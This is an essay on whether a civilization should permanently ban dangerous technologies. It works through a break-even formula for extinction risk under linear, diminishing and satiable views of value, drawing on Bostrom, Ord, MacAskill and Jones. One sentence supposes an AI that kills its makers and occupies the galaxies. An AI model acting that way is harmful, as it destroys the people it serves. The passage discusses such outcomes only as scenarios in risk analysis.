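# Diminishing returns to cosmic resources and the cost of permanent technological restraint

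## The wager behind a permanent ban, and how to compute its break-even point

Permanent technological restraint means giving up forever a technology that could destroy the civilization that builds it. Candidates include advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) and machine intelligence. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) saw significant risks of human extinction or comparable disaster in all three. Some of these technologies would also help a civilization settle other stars, so a ban may keep it alive but small. How much it loses by staying small depends on how value grows with resources. If a thousand settled galaxies are a thousand times as good as one, a civilization that stays at home loses nearly all the value it could have had. It may lose very little if returns diminish, so that each further galaxy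 adds less value than the one before.

Bostrom leans heavily towards the first answer. He classifies it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. He says a stable global regime that blocks further technological change could lead to this outcome. He treats such "permanent stagnation" as comparable in seriousness to extinction. This ranking is reasonable only if a civilization below maturity would realize a small fraction of the value open to it, and philosophers disagree about whether it would.

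### The wager

A restrained civilization survives but permanently forgoes certain technologies, and so commands only a small part of the resources it could have reached. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, partly written with Fin Moorhouse) uses a scale on which extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1. The best feasible future is defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The restrained civilization's future has some value s on this scale, called its retained share.

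The choice then has two branches. Accepting the ban yields s for certain. Going ahead yields the best feasible future with probability 1 − p and extinction with probability p:

value of the ban = s

value of going ahead = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

The two are equally good when s = 1 − p. The break-even catastrophe probability is therefore

p* = 1 − s

Going ahead has the higher expected value if the risk of catastrophe is below p*, and the ban does if the risk is above it. The more a restrained civilization keeps (the higher s is), the lower p* is. With s = 0.9, the ban is better at any risk above 10%. With s = 0.5, the break-even point is 50%. With s = 0.0001, it is 99.99%, so going ahead is better even at a 99.9% risk of extinction.

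The formula also converts a risk estimate into the share s needed to justify a ban. Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20%. For superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives median forecasts of human extinction of around 5% and uses 15% for a wider class of catastrophes. At a risk of 15% the ban wins only if s exceeds 0.85, and at 5% only if s exceeds 0.95. These estimates are rough stand-ins for p, which should cover only the danger that the ban would remove. Even so, they show that a restrained future worth half of the best feasible one would fall well short of justifying a permanent ban.

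### How much a ban puts out of reach

The accelerating expansion of space sets an upper limit on the resources a civilization could reach. Light leaving Earth today will never catch up with galaxies that are now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) named everything within that distance the affectable universe. He also extended astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale, which classifies civilizations by the power they command. The levels of the scale are natural stopping points, since a civilization can apparently perfect its use of the resources at one level far more easily than it can reach the next.

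| Rung | Available starlight (watts) | Share of the top rung |
|---|---|---|
| Planet: sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^−30 |
| Star: the Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^26 | 10^−20 |
| Galaxy: the Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 10^−9 |
| Affectable universe | 4 × 10^46 | 1 |

The Sun's output is about a billion times the sunlight that Earth intercepts. The top rung, the affectable universe, holds some 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, usually rounded to 10^22. Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues (2005), in *A Map of the Universe*, estimated that radio signals from Earth would eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars, near the lower end of Ord's range. The affectable universe emits only as much light as 10^20 Suns, because the average star is much fainter than the Sun. Counting stars instead of watts can therefore change a result by a factor of a hundred. Both counts are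 upper bounds, since a civilization whose ships reached a tenth of the speed of light could get to only a thousandth of the matter, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

A future confined to Earth would be tiny by comparison, but still very large by familiar standards. Humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of the solar power that reaches the planet. To estimate how many people could live if nobody ever left, Bostrom assumed that Earth stays habitable for at least another billion years and can sustainably support at least a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of normal length. With ten billion people at a time, it would be 10^17 lives. Newberry cautions in *How many lives does the future hold* that Bostrom's estimates are of how many people could exist, not how many we should expect, and that Bostrom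 meant them to be extremely conservative.

What a civilization bans determines which rung it stays on. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) distinguishes several things that space regulation could cover: the number of objects sent into orbit, the use of resources elsewhere in the solar system, and the use of resources beyond it. A strict limit on objects sent into orbit would leave humanity on the planetary rung, while a rule against using resources beyond the solar system would still allow it the whole output of the Sun. Limits on AI or biotechnology are separate measures, and a world that outlawed engineered pathogens could still settle the galaxy.

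Some bans would nevertheless block expansion into space even if they weren't written with space in mind. Ord points out that a craft travelling between groups of galaxies must survive for millions of years, perhaps by repairing itself, and must then slow down and build a new outpost. Such journeys would be particularly hard for biological humans. Bostrom expects large-scale settlement to rely on automated probes that copy themselves. A civilization that forbade self-replicating machines, or machines able to act without supervision for very long periods, might be unable to reach the higher rungs for that reason alone. It might also make poorer use of the resources it has, since in Bostrom's account mature technology lets a civilization gather more matter and energy and get more value from each unit.

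### Linear, concave and bounded value

Converting a civilization's share of resources into a retained share of value requires a view about how value depends on resources. The relevant quantity is the best attainable value, which is the most good a civilization could achieve with a given stock of resources. For example, a restrained civilization might have 1 unit of resources and an unrestrained one 100.

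On a linear view, the best attainable value is proportional to resources. The larger civilization can achieve a hundred times as much, so s = 0.01 and p* = 0.99.

On a concave view, each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before. Suppose value grows with the square root of resources. The larger civilization then achieves ten times as much value as the smaller, which gives s = 0.1 and p* = 0.9. Square-root value still has no upper limit, so enough resources will always produce a future a million times better than a given one.

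On a bounded view, value cannot exceed some finite ceiling. A convenient formula for value is R/(R + k), where R is the quantity of resources and k, the half-value scale, is the quantity at which value reaches half its ceiling of 1. If k is 1 unit, the restrained civilization reaches 0.5 and its larger rival about 0.99, so s is about 0.505 and p* about 0.495. The result depends on k, because a ceiling favours restraint only if a small civilization can get close to it. If k were a tenth of a unit, the smaller civilization would reach 0.91, about 91% of what the larger one could achieve. If k were a million units, both would be so far below the ceiling that value would be almost proportional to resources, and s would fall back to about 0.01.

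### Curved value and aversion to risk

Someone may also prefer the safe branch because they are averse to risk, even if returns don't diminish. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers someone who values each extra unit of some good, such as a year of healthy life, as much as the last. This person can choose between 30 units for certain and a 50% chance of 100 units, with nothing otherwise. The gamble has an expected value of 50 units, but most people would judge it permissible to take the 30.

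Pettigrew stipulates that value is linear, so the preference for the sure 30 must come from giving extra weight to the worse outcomes. One simple rule of this sort squares the probability of the better outcome. The gamble is then worth a quarter of 100, or 25, which is less than the sure 30. Diminishing value would lead to the same choice if the person's value followed the square root of the quantity, because the sure thing would be worth about 5.5 and the gamble 5.

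The distinction matters to the wager because curvature changes s, while risk aversion changes only how s combines with p. Under the squaring rule, going ahead is worth (1 − p)², so the break-even point becomes 1 − √s. It falls from 10% to about 5% for s = 0.9 and from 50% to about 29% for s = 0.5, but only from 99.99% to 99% for s = 0.0001. Someone who thinks that restraint forfeits almost all value would need to be far more risk-averse than this before a ban looked attractive at ordinary levels of risk.

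Standard expected utility theory excludes such rules because it requires an agent to weigh each outcome by its unadjusted probability. Pettigrew argues that morality does not require this of anyone. In his view, a theory of the good determines which ends to pursue but not how much risk one may take in pursuing them.

### Value defined by gambles

Within expected utility theory, p* = 1 − s follows from how value is defined. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider moral views that rank all prospects from better to worse and satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. A theorem then guarantees a numerical value function that reproduces the ranking. The function has no natural zero or unit, so they can set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Every other value comes from a comparison with gambles between those two outcomes. A future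 has value 0.9 exactly when it is as good as a 90% chance of the best feasible future combined with a 10% chance of extinction.

That comparison is the wager itself. Saying that a restrained future has s = 0.9 means the same as saying that it breaks even with going ahead at a 10% risk, so the formula only restates the judgement. Someone who decides that a risk of up to 10% would be worth running, writes down s = 0.9 and then derives p* = 0.1 has only recovered the number they started with.

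The number becomes informative when it has independent support, such as a principle about the value of lives. If each additional life of a given quality adds the same amount of value, whatever happens in the rest of the universe, then s can be calculated by counting lives, without relying on feelings about extinction. Judgements about less extreme gambles can also help, such as a choice between ten settled star systems for certain and an even chance of thirty or one. Enough of these judgements would trace a curve that could be extended to cosmic scales, though extending it could introduce further errors.

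Such support is most clearly needed where intuition and theory conflict. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a short summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, compares an excellent society of a hundred billion people, which they call common-sense utopia, with a gamble that offers a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They admit that their intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed society. If those intuitions are right, s for that society is above 0.1. They conclude that the intuition is mistaken, because the moral theories that would support it seem implausible to them on other grounds. A reader who trusts the intuition more than the case against those theories may instead treat it as evidence for them.

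Pettigrew's approach avoids the circle. If value has a measure of its own, such as total happiness, then we can estimate s without considering gambles. But p* = 1 − s then follows only with the further premise that people ought to maximize expected value. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that, on either approach, the better prospect is not always the one to choose. A person might accept that the gamble is better and still hold that nobody may take such a risk with other people's lives. And on some moral views certain futures are incomparable, in which case s may be undefined.

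### When the ban leaks, ends or fails to protect

The formula assumes that the ban works, that it lasts and that the restrained civilization faces no further danger. It also assumes that any civilization that goes ahead and survives reaches the best feasible future, which overstates the value of going ahead.

The break-even point does not always depend on the first assumption. Suppose that the ban holds with probability w and that its failure returns everyone to the original gamble. The ban is then worth ws + (1 − w)(1 − p), which equals 1 − p exactly when s = 1 − p. An unreliable ban does less good or harm than a reliable one, but the break-even point is the same. It changes only if failure changes the risk, as it would if the ban drove the technology into secret programmes run by less careful people.

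By Ord's calculation, the affectable universe loses only about one part in five billion of its volume each year, so a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies. If the wait made the technology safe, a million-year ban would keep 99.98% of the attainable value even on a linear view, and would be worth accepting at any risk above 0.02%. The wager therefore applies to permanent bans, which many opponents of dangerous technologies are not asking for. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against rushing to superintelligence on the grounds that "now or never" is a false dichotomy and the real alternative to haste is to take the time to do the job properly. Bostrom also doubts that a plateau would last forever, because the longer it continues, the more likely a civilization is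 to break out, either upwards to technological maturity or downwards to collapse and perhaps extinction.

The third assumption rules out that downward exit. Without that assumption, if the restrained civilization survives with probability q, the ban is worth qs, and the break-even risk rises to 1 − qs. With s = 0.9 and q = 0.8, it goes from 10% to 28%. A civilization on one planet is especially exposed because a single disaster can reach everyone. A billion years is ten million centuries, so an extinction risk of one in a million per century would cut the expected duration to about a million centuries, a tenth of the full span. On a view that values the future by the number of lives in it, Bostrom's 10^16 would fall to 10^15.

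## The view that value grows in proportion to resources

Total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is the most familiar linear view. On this view, every unused star is a loss. Bostrom (2003) estimated the size of that loss in *Astronomical Waste*.

### Lives lost per second

Bostrom considered the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, which has roughly 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform perhaps 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs at most about 10^17. One such computer could therefore run 10^25 simulated human minds at a time, and computers around every star in the supercluster could run 10^38. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster forfeits 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 every second. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind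 could be a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with biological humans. With ten billion people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would forfeit more than 10^13 potential lives.

The two estimates differ by a factor of 10^15, but Bostrom's argument requires only that both are huge. The argument is also compatible with non-utilitarian accounts of what makes a life good, which could include friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty. But it requires that one person's welfare never counts for less because many other people are happy too, and that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs.

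Bostrom thinks even these conditions can be loosened, provided some significant part of the good still adds up across people. Suppose variety makes up 99.9% of the value of a civilization around one star and doesn't increase as the civilization spreads, while the number of good lives makes up the other 0.1%. Across 10^22 stars, the part that depends on numbers grows 10^22-fold, so the whole civilization is about 10^19 times as good as it was around one star. At cosmic scale, value on this mixed view therefore grows almost exactly in proportion to resources.

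### Delay and permanent loss

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although these figures might seem to call for the fastest possible technological progress. If the resources last for T years, a delay of D years loses about D/T of their value, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains about 1% of it. If T is a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would cancel that gain. At the slower rate of loss that Ord calculated, it would take a delay of 50 million years. A total utilitarian should therefore welcome a pause of a few decades or centuries if it makes expansion even slightly more likely to succeed.

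A 10-million-year moratorium loses about 1% of the value and then allows expansion, whereas permanent confinement to one star loses all but one part in 10^13, even if only the supercluster's resources are counted. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so his advice to minimize existential risk does not support a ban that reduces the risk of extinction by making stagnation certain. A reference entry with the same title as Bostrom's paper, *Astronomical waste*, uses that phrase for the loss from delay and suggests "astronomical stakes" for the loss from failed or flawed expansion, which is the kind a permanent ban would cause.

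All of this counts it as a loss when people never come to exist. On a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, so the absence of those other people is not a loss to anyone. Bostrom estimated that, on this view, sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote, a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease. Someone with this view has little reason to regret that galaxies stay empty, but could still object to a ban because the forbidden technology might have given living people much longer lives.

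### Why distant regions should add up

Bostrom assumes that welfare adds up across people. The main argument for that assumption rests on separability, the principle that the value of adding some lives does not depend on unaffected lives elsewhere. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, illustrate it with a group of people who leave Earth, found a colony around a distant star and lose all contact with home, so that neither group will ever affect the other. It seems that the colonists should be able to make important decisions without knowing how many people live on Earth or how well those people are doing.

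Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average wellbeing, does not let colonists ignore the wellbeing of people on Earth when deciding whether to found a new settlement. If the settlers would live at a wellbeing level of 5, the settlement raises the overall average and is an improvement when billions of people on Earth live at level 3, but it makes things worse when they live at level 9. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995) rules out a similar dependence across time by using a principle on which the wellbeing of the dead has no bearing on present choices.

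The principle has surprisingly strong consequences when combined with a few standard assumptions:

- If the same people exist either way, an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better.
- Trade-offs between people's wellbeing are gradual, without sudden jumps.
- It makes no difference which particular people have which level of wellbeing.
- For any population there is a critical level, meaning a level of wellbeing at which one extra life makes the world neither better nor worse.

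Blackorby and colleagues report that only one family of views satisfies all of these together with separability. Its members rank populations by

V = Σ [g(u) − g(c)]

where the sum runs over everyone who ever lives, u is a person's lifetime wellbeing, c is the critical level and g is some increasing function. Total utilitarianism is the case in which g(u) = u and c = 0. A positive c gives critical-level utilitarianism, on which a life must be better than some threshold before it adds value. The family also includes prioritarianism, on which benefits to worse-off people count for more, because g may flatten out as wellbeing rises.

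The critical level has to be the same for every population. If adding someone at level c to one population leaves its value unchanged, separability implies that this does not depend on the rest of the population, so adding someone at level c to any other population must also leave its value unchanged.

A region with n people at level u contributes n[g(u) − g(c)], so a thousand identical regions contribute a thousand times as much, and value grows in proportion to resources. The curve in g does not change this, because g applies to each person's level and not to the number of people. At the scale of a city or a planet, doubling resources may well let people do more than twice as much, or less. But the linear view requires proportionality only across regions large enough to offer much the same opportunities.

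Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, don't think that accepting separability in some cases commits anyone to accepting it between all pairs of people. They point out that the welfare of ancient Egyptians seems obviously irrelevant to whether someone should have a child today, as does the welfare of aliens in unreachable galaxies. But an egalitarian might object to inequality among people who trade with each other or share a political community, and so care how a new child would fare compared with its neighbours.

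That exception only slightly weakens the case that value grows in proportion to resources on a cosmic scale. Journeys between groups of galaxies take millions of years, so their inhabitants would hardly trade or share a government. If separability holds between such distant settlements, total value is proportional to their number, even if separability fails within each one. A critic would have to argue that the value of lives in one galaxy depends on the lives in another just because both descend from the same civilization.

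### From certain outcomes to gambles

The theorem concerns outcomes that are certain, but the wager over a ban involves risk. Someone could rank such outcomes by the total, T, and still evaluate gambles by the square root of T. They would agree that more good lives are always better, but would apply diminishing returns when comparing a sure thing with a gamble.

Separability counts against this combination as well. Suppose the lost colonists must choose between a policy that is certain to add 10 units of value and one with an even chance of adding 30 or nothing. If nobody else exists, the sure policy scores √10, about 3.16, and the gamble scores half of √30, about 2.74. If people on Earth already contribute 100 units, the sure policy scores √110, about 10.49, and the gamble averages 10.70. The better choice therefore depends on whether there are people on Earth, even though the colonists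 will never hear from them again.

The curve 1 − e^(−T/k) passes this test, since a fixed background population never changes the choice, and it still puts a ceiling on value. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) contains a theorem that excludes this curve too. The theorem assumes two dominance conditions, one across possible states of the world and the other across individuals, and derives a value function that adds up across both. It does not assume expected utility theory. The exponential curve conflicts with the theorem because it can count against a gamble that is good for each person, merely because they would all win or lose together. Anyone who wants a ceiling on total value must therefore reject at least one of the theorem's premises.

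Separability also has unwelcome implications. Total utilitarianism leads to the repugnant conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. A positive critical level avoids this but leads to the sadistic conclusion, on which adding good lives can be worse than adding bad ones. With a critical level of 30, a world containing one person at −30 is better than a world containing four people at 10. Blackorby and colleagues prove that no separable view meeting their basic axioms avoids both conclusions, unless it sometimes favours creating lives that are not worth living. They choose a positive critical level. A reader who finds both conclusions intolerable has a serious reason to give up separability, which the argument for linear value depends on.

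### The share that a confined civilization keeps

On the linear view, the retained share s is the fraction of available resources that a society uses. The affectable universe has about 10^22 stars, so an ideal society around one of them has s = 10^−22. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* puts the figure at one 20-billionth for an ideal society that fills the Milky Way, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

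Bans can also limit what a civilization does with each star. Bostrom estimates that a star could support 10^10 biological people or 10^25 simulated ones. If simulated lives are as good as biological ones, a ban on creating them would reduce the value a civilization can achieve by a factor of 10^15, even if it settles every star it can reach.

| Future | Retained share (s) | Break-even catastrophe probability (p*) |
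|---|---|---|
| Milky Way, best technology | 5 × 10^−11 | 99.999999995% |
| All reachable stars, biological people only | 10^−15 | 1 − 10^−15 |
| One star, best technology | 10^−22 | 1 − 10^−22 |
| One star, biological people only | 10^−37 | 1 − 10^−37 |

Nobody can estimate a risk precisely enough to distinguish these break-even points from certainty. Adding a critical level makes little difference. If lives in the small civilization exceeded the critical level by a thousand times as much as lives in the large one, s for one star would still be only 10^−19. If most people in the future lived below the critical level, however, expansion would be worse than extinction, and further expansion would make it worse still.

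Forethought attaches a condition to the Milky Way figure, which is that nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use. Aliens might. Suppose they would eventually take whatever humanity leaves and achieve a fraction a of the value that humanity could have achieved there. They would do so after human extinction as well as around a confined human civilization, so both outcomes improve. A civilization with a share x of the resources would then have

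s = [x + a(1 − x) − a] / (1 − a) = x

and the break-even point would not move. It would move a great deal if the catastrophe itself spread through space. An AI that killed its makers and went on to occupy the galaxies would keep aliens out of them. A ban would then protect the aliens' contribution as well as humanity's, and s would be close to a, which could be far larger than 10^−22.

The figures in the table also assume that a civilization lasts long enough to get the value of all those stars. *High risk, low reward*, a paper in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, uses a simple model in which every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century and 999 centuries' worth at 0.1%.

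Growth does not necessarily give the unrestrained civilization the higher expected value. If the value of each century grows with the square of the time elapsed, a civilization that still faces a 20% risk per century can expect 180v. A restrained civilization with no growth and a 0.1% risk per century can expect 999v, more than five times as much, even though value is linear in resources. The case against a ban therefore relies on what the paper calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The paper argues that this hypothesis lacks good support. Spreading beyond one planet should help, but if the journey took a million years, a civilization with even a 0.1% risk per century would almost certainly die out before its ships arrived.

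### Forgoing superintelligence for good

Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to destroy nearly everything of value, but he thinks giving up superintelligence permanently would be a catastrophic mistake. He supports delay until people can build it safely and treats permanent abstention as an unlikely hypothetical.

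Soares sorts futures into seven classes and gives rough odds for "unboosted humans", people who never develop advanced AI or radically enhance their own intelligence. The odds below, and the percentages derived from them, assume that aliens do not interfere.

| Outcome | Meaning | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of potential value | 10 | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Loses more than 5%, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilizations | 50 | 68% |
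| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with fairly happy lives like those of 2022 | 2 | 3% |
| Conscious "meh" | Below that, but no worse than an empty universe, with much conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1 | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | ~0 | ~0% |

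These are optimistic odds for a civilization that has given up its most powerful technology. Soares gives them because he expects people of present-day intelligence to settle a great many stars eventually, as long as groups can always leave and try new ways of living. Unreached resources therefore play only a small part in his main case. They matter in a harsher version where nobody is free to leave, because there he sees a large chance that society gets stuck in a bad state and never makes much use of the stars.

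Soares gives more weight to better minds. He thinks that working out what the future should contain is a subtle problem and that human brains, with fewer than ten slots of working memory, are poorly suited to it. Enormous numbers of unenhanced people might do some of the same work by collaborating over a very long time, but his default guess is that a future without superintelligence would be orders of magnitude worse than one that used it safely.

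That guess is hard to reconcile with the table. A 14% chance of at least 95% of the potential value gives s of at least 0.13, even if every other outcome is worth nothing. (A weak dystopia could lower this, but he considers that unlikely.) If weak utopias are nearly as good as his definition allows, s is about 0.8. The break-even risk is then between 20% and 87%, depending almost entirely on how much better the best futures are than glorious human civilizations. Soares describes the numbers as unstable guesses, so the inconsistency may not mean much. But it does show that his case depends much more on how good different futures would be than on how many stars they could use.

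Most of the remaining reduction in s comes from the possibility of alien takeover. Soares gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower unboosted humans and a 30% chance that an AI built by aliens would do so, leaving a 20% chance that humans keep control. If futures with either kind of takeover have no value, s falls to between 0.03 and 0.16, and the break-even risk rises to between 84% and 97%.

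This part of the argument is the most speculative. Soares reasons that intelligent life appeared on Earth fairly early in cosmic history, which would be a coincidence if such life were very rare but is expected if life is common and expanding civilizations soon occupy all the available space. Since none has reached us, he estimates that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light years away and that humanity's likely domain is a sphere about 250 million light years in radius. By volume, that sphere contains around 70,000 of the 20 billion galaxies. The retained share for one star would rise from 10^−22 to about 3 × 10^−17, which makes no practical difference to the wager if value grows in proportion to resources.

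### Near-certain extinction instead of a good society

The most common objection to linear value is that it leads to fanaticism, a willingness to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vastly larger one. Forethought gives the example of a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia, confined to our solar system, and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise.

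On the linear view, the gamble is worth roughly 10^17 times as much as the good society. A near-best future has a value of at least 0.9, so the gamble is worth about 10^−5, while the good society is worth 10^−22. The gamble would still be better if its chance of success were only one in 10^21. Most people would regard a 99.999% probability of killing everyone as a decisive reason to refuse. Adding modest risk aversion to the linear view does not justify refusing. Under the rule that squares the probability of the better outcome, the gamble is still worth about 10^−10, a trillion times as much as the good society. The rule would have to raise the probability to the fifth power before the good society was worth more.

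Defenders of the linear view can reply that a theory of value need not determine how anyone should act. Forethought notes that the view is compatible with a prohibition on fanatical gambles with other people's lives. A government could then accept a permanent ban while believing it to be the less valuable prospect.

The prohibition settles who may take the gamble, but it doesn't change the linear view's strange ranking of the two prospects. Suppose a natural process, rather than anyone's choice, will produce one or the other. On the linear view, an impartial observer should still hope for the gamble, with its near-certain extinction, over the guaranteed good society. If that hope seems as mistaken as choosing the gamble, the problem is in the theory of value, and a rule about permissible action cannot fix it.

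The prohibition also needs a threshold. A rule that forbids a 99.999% risk of extinction doesn't determine whether a risk of 5% or 15% is acceptable, and that is the range where people disagree about dangerous technologies. Whoever sets the threshold has to justify it, and on a linear view they can't do so by appealing to the value of the restrained future, because p* is practically 1. The decision about a ban would then depend on a theory of acceptable risk, and the cosmic numbers wouldn't affect it on either side of the threshold.

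A rule against endangering lives also doesn't cover every fanatical choice. A society in our solar system could sacrifice 99% of its own value to raise its chance of one day settling the affectable universe by one in 10^21. Nobody would have to die, and on the linear view the expected gain is about ten times the loss. Blocking this trade would take a broader rule against chasing tiny probabilities, or a ceiling on value. The linear view could also dominate the decisions of a person who is unsure whether value is linear, even if they give it only a small credence, if its stakes are counted in full.

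## The view that people's wants are soon satisfied

Few people want anything that would require a galaxy's resources. Someone who wants a long, comfortable and interesting life for themselves, their family and their friends could have nearly all of it with a tiny fraction of one star's output. If ten billion people split the Sun's light equally, each would have more than a thousand times as much power as all of humanity uses today. If the value of the future depends on how fully people get what they want, a civilization might lose very little by staying at one star.

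### Satiable and insatiable values

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call values resource-satiable if a modest quantity of resources can almost fully satisfy them. One of their examples is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone, plus futuristic healthcare and entertainment. In a world economy 50 to 75 times as large as that of 2017, the income would cost 5% of output. The economy would have to double about six times to reach that size, while humanity's energy use could double more than 40 times before it used all of the Sun's output.

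On this view, most people's desire for power also levels off quickly. Most people would rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Both options give control of one life on average, so preferring the sure thing shows that they value control of each additional life less, on average, than control of the first.

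An agent with insatiable values would accept gambles that a person with easily satisfied wants would refuse. Suppose the agent's utility is proportional to the resources it controls, and it owns one galaxy. It is offered a coin toss that would leave it with 2.1 galaxies on heads and nothing on tails. The agent accepts, because the toss is worth 1.05 galaxies on average. It would keep accepting the same odds on everything it owned, and after ten tosses it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of owning anything. A person who gets half of everything they could ever want from a thousandth of a galaxy would refuse the first toss, because one galaxy already gives them 99.9% of the maximum.

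Bostrom and colleagues claim only that many values level off in this way, and only over reasonable ranges of spending. They mainly consider how a very rich society should divide its wealth between satiable and insatiable values, not whether it should accept a ban. But the distinction makes restraint appealing. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, Lukas Gloor found common-sense utopia attractive because it offers continuity to people who already exist, many of whom have no goals that require vast resources. Gloor accepted that other considerations might matter morally, but did not want them to overwhelm what existing people want for themselves and their loved ones.

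### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Economists have a standard way of describing satiation, and Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, used it to calculate how much extinction risk faster economic growth could justify. *American Economic Review: Insights* published Jones's article in 2024. A person who consumes c in a year has utility

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Death has utility 0, and average consumption in the United States today counts as c = 1. The number γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c. As consumption rises, 1/c shrinks towards zero, so utility approaches ū and never exceeds it. The same happens for every γ above 1. At γ = 1 the formula becomes ū + log c, which has no upper limit, nor does utility for any γ below 1.

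The constant ū determines how good life is compared with death, so Jones estimated it from what people give up to avoid dying. American estimates put the value of a statistical life at about $10 million for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. A year at today's American standard must therefore have a utility of 6 in the formula's units. With γ = 2, that utility equals ū − 1, so ū = 7.

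With γ = 2, an average American already has 6/7, or 86%, of the highest utility that consumption could provide. The share rises to 92% with γ = 3, where the ceiling is 6.5, and falls to under 6% with γ = 1.01, where the ceiling is 106. If a ban froze everyone at today's average American standard of living, and the alternative was to reach the ceiling at once, the retained share s for γ = 2 would be 6/7 and the break-even risk would be 1/7, about 14%.

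Jones's own cutoffs are lower, because he assumes that a society without advanced AI would keep growing at 2% a year. He adds up everyone's utility over the whole future, with later years discounted, and calls the total U. Adopting AI brings a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. It is worthwhile if that risk is below

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

This is the formula p* = 1 − s, where the retained share s is the ratio of the two totals. In the main case, Jones sets mortality at 1% a year and discounts future utility by another 1% a year, for a total of 2%. For γ = 2, a constant utility of 7 then adds up to 7/0.02 = 350 for each person alive at the start. Without AI, utility falls short of its level at perfect satiation by an amount that shrinks by 2% a year. This shortfall adds up to 1/0.04 = 25, which leaves a total of 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the shortfall is 8.3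 and the total is 341.7. If AI gives everyone infinite consumption immediately, the total is 350. The retained share is therefore 325/341.7 = 0.951 with 10% growth and 325/350 = 0.929 with infinite consumption.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
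| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3 and mortality doesn't change, even infinite consumption can't justify a 10% risk of extinction. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff for acceptable risk is very close to the median forecast of about 5% for extinction from superintelligence, so the arguments for and against a ban would be roughly balanced. With γ = 1.01, the case for a ban would easily fail.

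Jones also considers a society that can decide how long to use a dangerous technology. Suppose each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. The society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss from another year then equals the gain. With γ = 2, this happens after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), it happens after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached one in three. If people's wants are soon satisfied, the society should therefore stop once people are rich enough, which may be some way above their present standard of living.

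### How far the curve can be trusted

The ceiling on utility depends on γ, and the evidence about γ comes from ordinary economic behaviour. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), puts the measured value at around 1.5. Jones's formula then gives a cutoff of 17% for infinite consumption, more than twice the figure for γ = 2. Observations of saving and investment cannot show what people would gain from a millionfold rise in consumption. At familiar incomes, a γ of 0.99 would be almost impossible to distinguish from 1.01. But with a γ of 0.99, utility would have no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

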